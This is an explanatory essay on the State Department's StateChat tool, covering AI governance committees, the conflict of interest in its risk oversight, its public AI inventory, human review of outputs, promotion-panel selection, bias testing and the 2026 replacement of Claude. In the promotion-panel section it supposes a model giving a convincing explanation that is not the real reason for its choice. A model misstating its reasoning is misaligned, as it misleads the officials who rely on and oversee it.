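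### Writing the rules while building the tool

The department's 2026 playbook advises other agencies to develop technology and policy together and to learn from experiments, Nextgov/FCW reported. Graviss's six-month campaigns had taken the same approach.

The main argument for managing risk during adoption is that people who write rules before a tool exists have to guess how others will use it. StateChat's first testers found almost immediately that they needed to upload documents, which a cautious lawyer in 2023 might have banned. The useful questions were which documents to allow and who could see them. Waiting for perfect rules is also risky, because staff with no approved tool may turn to a public one.

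The main argument against this approach is that a team that has built something tends to write rules that permit it. Once thousands of colleagues depend on a tool, a rule that would shut it down becomes very hard to impose. Some harm may also occur before anyone has written the relevant rule. In September 2024, when StateChat was already in use, Graviss wrote that the department was still developing its guidance on managing AI that could affect people's rights or safety.

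The StateChat team worked with security specialists from the start, according to the State Department's playbook, while features and user guidance could change along the way. This division seems right, because the department can't take back a leaked cable the way it can rewrite a bad prompt guide. Decisions about people's careers or visas should get the same early attention as security, since the harm can be just as hard to undo.

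### Who approved what

By September 2024, the department had several layers of AI governance. The deputy secretary for management and resources chaired the top layer, the Enterprise Governance Board, and Graviss was vice chair when it met to discuss AI. Below it, the Enterprise Data and AI Council, which Graviss chaired, set policy and standards for the whole department. Its members were mostly deputy assistant secretaries, the senior managers just below the heads of bureaus.

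The AI Steering Committee dealt with more practical questions, such as whether a proposed use met privacy and records rules. In 2023 its members were technical experts. By the following September the department's chief information security officer had joined the Responsible AI Official as co-chair, and the committee had 18 voting members, including the offices responsible for human rights, consular affairs and civil rights. The broader membership was an improvement, because a records expert can't be expected to know how a tool might treat visa applicants.

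Suppose a consular office wanted a model to flag visa applications for closer examination. Under the process Graviss set out in the compliance plan, the office would first need his approval. It would then have to adopt safeguards and certify every year that it was following them. If Graviss or the committee found that the office wasn't following them, it would have to shut the model down, and could restart it only with a plan approved by the Center for Analytics. Graviss would also review and report any waivers of the safeguards.

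### The independence problem

The process let Graviss stop a risky tool, but his job was also to spread AI through the department. The Responsible AI Official reported to him, and his center built StateChat. If the official's testers found a serious flaw just before a launch, she would have to report it to Graviss, who most wanted the launch to go ahead.

The testers were independent in the narrower sense that they hadn't built the tools they assessed. That still helps, because developers tend to test the uses they had in mind. According to the playbook, independent testers assessed StateChat before its launch for qualities such as safety, privacy and reliability, across ten categories of risk chosen for diplomatic work. Security testing also led to the repair of at least one flaw, the leak of users' prompts that Fletcher described in June 2024.

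A risk official who works close to the builders hears about projects early, when changes are easy to make, and can ask her boss to order them. An outside inspector might see a tool only when it was finished and have to choose between approving it and opposing it. Graviss also had his own reasons to avoid a scandal. These are good reasons to put a risk official inside the team, but the department could have done that and also given her a way to raise concerns without going through Graviss.

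Making the security chief co-chair helped somewhat, because the security chief's office belonged to the technology bureau and Graviss's Center for Analytics didn't. But security specialists mainly look for leaks and intruders, and are less likely to notice that a chatbot describes a protest in the government's terms. The department has since moved the center into the technology bureau, so if the committee still has the same co-chairs, both now work there.

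A better arrangement would let the Responsible AI Official take unresolved objections directly to the deputy secretary, and would have the department publish a summary of the test results for each major tool. The best evidence of the testers' independence would be a tool they delayed or stopped against Graviss's wishes, but he didn't mention one to the Senate.

The conflict was partly built into the federal rules. OMB's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, made chief AI officers responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and proposals, defines the State Department post a little more cautiously, with duties "to evaluate, oversee, and, if appropriate, facilitate" the responsible adoption of AI. The same text allows one person to be both chief AI officer and chief data officer, as Graviss was.

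In April 2025, OMB replaced its memorandum with M-25-21. Agencies must still manage the risks of high-impact AI, but the Trump administration presented chief AI officers mainly as advocates for the technology. The new memorandum was still in force in February 2026, when McMaster (2026) told Interior Department staff in *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* that the department's own rules were meant to complement it. An independent tester matters more now than under Graviss because the official above the tester is under more pressure to promote AI.

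### The public list of AI uses

Outsiders could check some of this through the inventory of AI uses that each agency has to publish every year. At State, Graviss's center collected the entries and he verified them.

In 2024 the department removed nine items from its public list, according to FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory*. They included a pilot that tried to forecast COVID-19 cases and violent events, a behavioral analytics test, and a tool for checking that aid had reached conflict zones. The department didn't respond when FedScoop asked why.

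The removals came about a week after OMB released draft guidance saying that agencies "must not remove retired or decommissioned use cases" and should mark them as no longer in use. State may have had innocent reasons, since several entries appeared to be duplicates and it had already closed the forecasting pilot. The guidance was only a draft, so State may not have broken a rule, but it still made a poor choice. A department that says it learns from pilots should want people to see which ones it ended, and a line explaining why it dropped the forecasting pilot might have kept another agency from trying the same thing.

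The State Department's list of AI uses nonetheless grew from 31 in 2023 to 51 in 2024, according to GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress. Generative AI uses rose from 1 to 18. State classified none of the 51 as affecting people's rights or safety in the government's consolidated *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. The Justice Department put 124 of its 240 uses in that category, while the Interior Department reported none.

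State's count of zero risky AI uses is plausible, since much of its AI translated, summarized or sorted documents, and public inventories leave out national security uses. But as far as the public could tell, Graviss's approval process for risky AI had nothing to approve, so it is hard to judge how well the process works.

### What employees are responsible for

At the June 2024 staff event, Graviss called responsible use a "team sport" and said that every employee would be responsible for using the technology "the right way", according to the transcript of his conversation with Blinken. In the same answer, he also mentioned the department's cybersecurity experts and responsible AI team.

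In the compliance plan three months later, Graviss described a stricter rule requiring a person to review every generative AI output for accuracy and appropriateness, whatever its audience. Allen had made a similar point at the June event, but emphasized public communications.

The rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much checking is enough. Suppose an officer asks StateChat to summarize 30 cables about a port project, reads the summary and finds nothing wrong. The summary leaves out one cable's warning that the contractor is under investigation, and the ambassador then praises the contractor in public. The officer reviewed the output, but could have caught the omission only by reading the cables, which would have taken most of the time the tool had saved.

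Holding the officer solely responsible would be unfair. If StateChat often leaves out warnings, the developers should have found this in testing and told users. If the officer's supervisor wanted the briefing in ten minutes, the supervisor also accepted the risk. Graviss's principle applies best to errors that a careful user could have noticed, such as a wrong name or an invented quotation.

The department could make the rule clearer by matching the amount of checking to the consequences of an error. An officer might skim a summary meant only for personal use, but check every factual claim in a cable against its source. The StateChat team already made a similar distinction for software. According to the playbook, critical functions had to be nearly perfect before launch, while less important ones could have some flaws. A shared log of mistakes would also help, because one officer can't tell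 whether an omission is isolated or part of a pattern.

Even careful review of individual drafts misses some risks. The compliance plan lists homogenization as a concern, meaning that AI may make people's work too similar. A single political report drafted with StateChat might be good, but if officers at 100 embassies start from the issues that the same model highlights, Washington could lose some of the variety in reporting that it needs. Risch had hoped that data would reduce groupthink at the department, but widespread use of one chatbot might increase it.

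Human review will also get harder. The department plans to move toward systems in which several AI agents work together on complex tasks, according to MeriTalk. If one agent finds the documents, another extracts the facts and a third writes the memo, a person who reviews only the memo may miss an error from the first step. It would be unfair to hold employees responsible for the final result unless they could see the intermediate ones.

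### The promotion panels

A harder case came up in June 2025, four months after Graviss left. According to Reuters, the department told staff in a cable that it would use StateChat to pick Foreign Service officers to serve on its selection boards. The boards evaluate officers each year and decide whether to promote them.

StateChat would choose only the judges, not the winners, so the plan is less alarming than it first sounds, but the choice of judges still matters. A panel mostly of officers who served in Europe might undervalue work in small African posts. If staff asked a language model to find "suitable" members, it might favor people whose records resembled those of past members, or give a different list when someone reworded the request. It might also give a convincing explanation that wasn't the real reason for its choice.

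The risk depends largely on what the staff asked StateChat to do. It could reasonably check a list of volunteers against written eligibility rules, such as those on rank and recent assignments. Staff could then verify the results and draw names at random from those who qualified, with limits to keep the panels balanced. Ordinary software could do the same job, and the department could explain the outcome to anyone who objected.

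Graviss's principle of employee responsibility doesn't help the officers up for promotion, because they never use the tool. They need a named official who can explain how the panel was chosen and replace it if something went wrong. The department should also compare StateChat's panels with those from earlier years to see whether certain regions, specialties or groups have lost seats.

Under the 2024 federal memorandum, agencies had to presume that AI affected people's rights if it played a major part in promotion decisions. Choosing the panel affects those decisions only indirectly, so an office could argue that the safeguards didn't apply. The department should have applied them anyway, since an unfair panel could hold back someone's career for years.

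### Bias and procurement

In his answer to Senator Shaheen about bias, Graviss discussed procurement as well as training and good data. He said the department needed the right policies and requirements so that companies would supply technology free of such biases.

No company can honestly promise that a language model is unbiased. The model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and people disagree about what counts as an unbiased account of, say, a border dispute. Good departmental data only partly helps, because the supplier has already trained the model on other material. The department's own cables also reflect who its diplomats talk to, often English speakers in the capital.

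The department could still use contracts to require suppliers' own test results, the right to run its own tests, and notice before a model changes. Its testers could then give the model two accounts of a protest that differ only in the name of the country, and compare the summaries. If the model called the protesters "activists" in one and "rioters" in the other, the department would have a specific problem to fix or warn users about. The testing team is probably a better defense against bias than anything a company can promise, but Graviss didn't mention it to Shaheen, though he had told Risch about it a few minutes earlier.

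The compliance plan also centralized purchasing. Graviss's center and the technology bureau had to approve any AI product, and offices had to try the department's shared tools before buying their own. This makes tools easier to monitor and withdraw, and it keeps 50 offices from negotiating separate contracts. The drawback is another conflict of interest, because the center that built StateChat could help decide whether a bureau was allowed to buy an alternative.

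Graviss now works for Atlassian, which wants agencies to buy its software. He therefore has a commercial interest when he advises them on adopting AI quickly or trusting suppliers, which he didn't have when he testified to the Senate. His advice may still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to what he said in office.

### Replacing Claude in 2026

StateChat has always depended on outside suppliers. Reuters reported in 2025 that it used technology from Palantir, a data analysis company, and Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service offers OpenAI's models. By early 2026 it was running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

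On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had been in a dispute with the Defense Department over safeguards meant to keep its technology out of mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported that Claude would be removed from StateChat. An anonymous source with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the directive validated the State Department's decision to base the tool on multiple models.

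An agency that can change models quickly is less exposed to a supplier's prices, failures or political troubles. By March 3, CGTN (2026) had carried a Reuters report of a State Department memo that said StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". Two NASA chatbots also relied on Claude, and it wasn't clear that they had another model to switch to.

But the switch had drawbacks. According to an internal document cited in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), employees who had built custom chatbots on Claude were asked to move to another approved model by March 6. The training data for the new model, GPT-4.1, also ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One (2026). That data would therefore not cover the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria in December 2024. Users could still give the model newer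 documents, but someone asking for quick background might get an outdated answer that sounded current.

A new model also makes some of the old test results unreliable, because it may follow instructions differently, leave out different details or show different biases. Trump's directive gave agencies six months to remove Anthropic's tools, so the department could have run both models on the same cables for a few weeks and compared their mistakes before moving everyone over.
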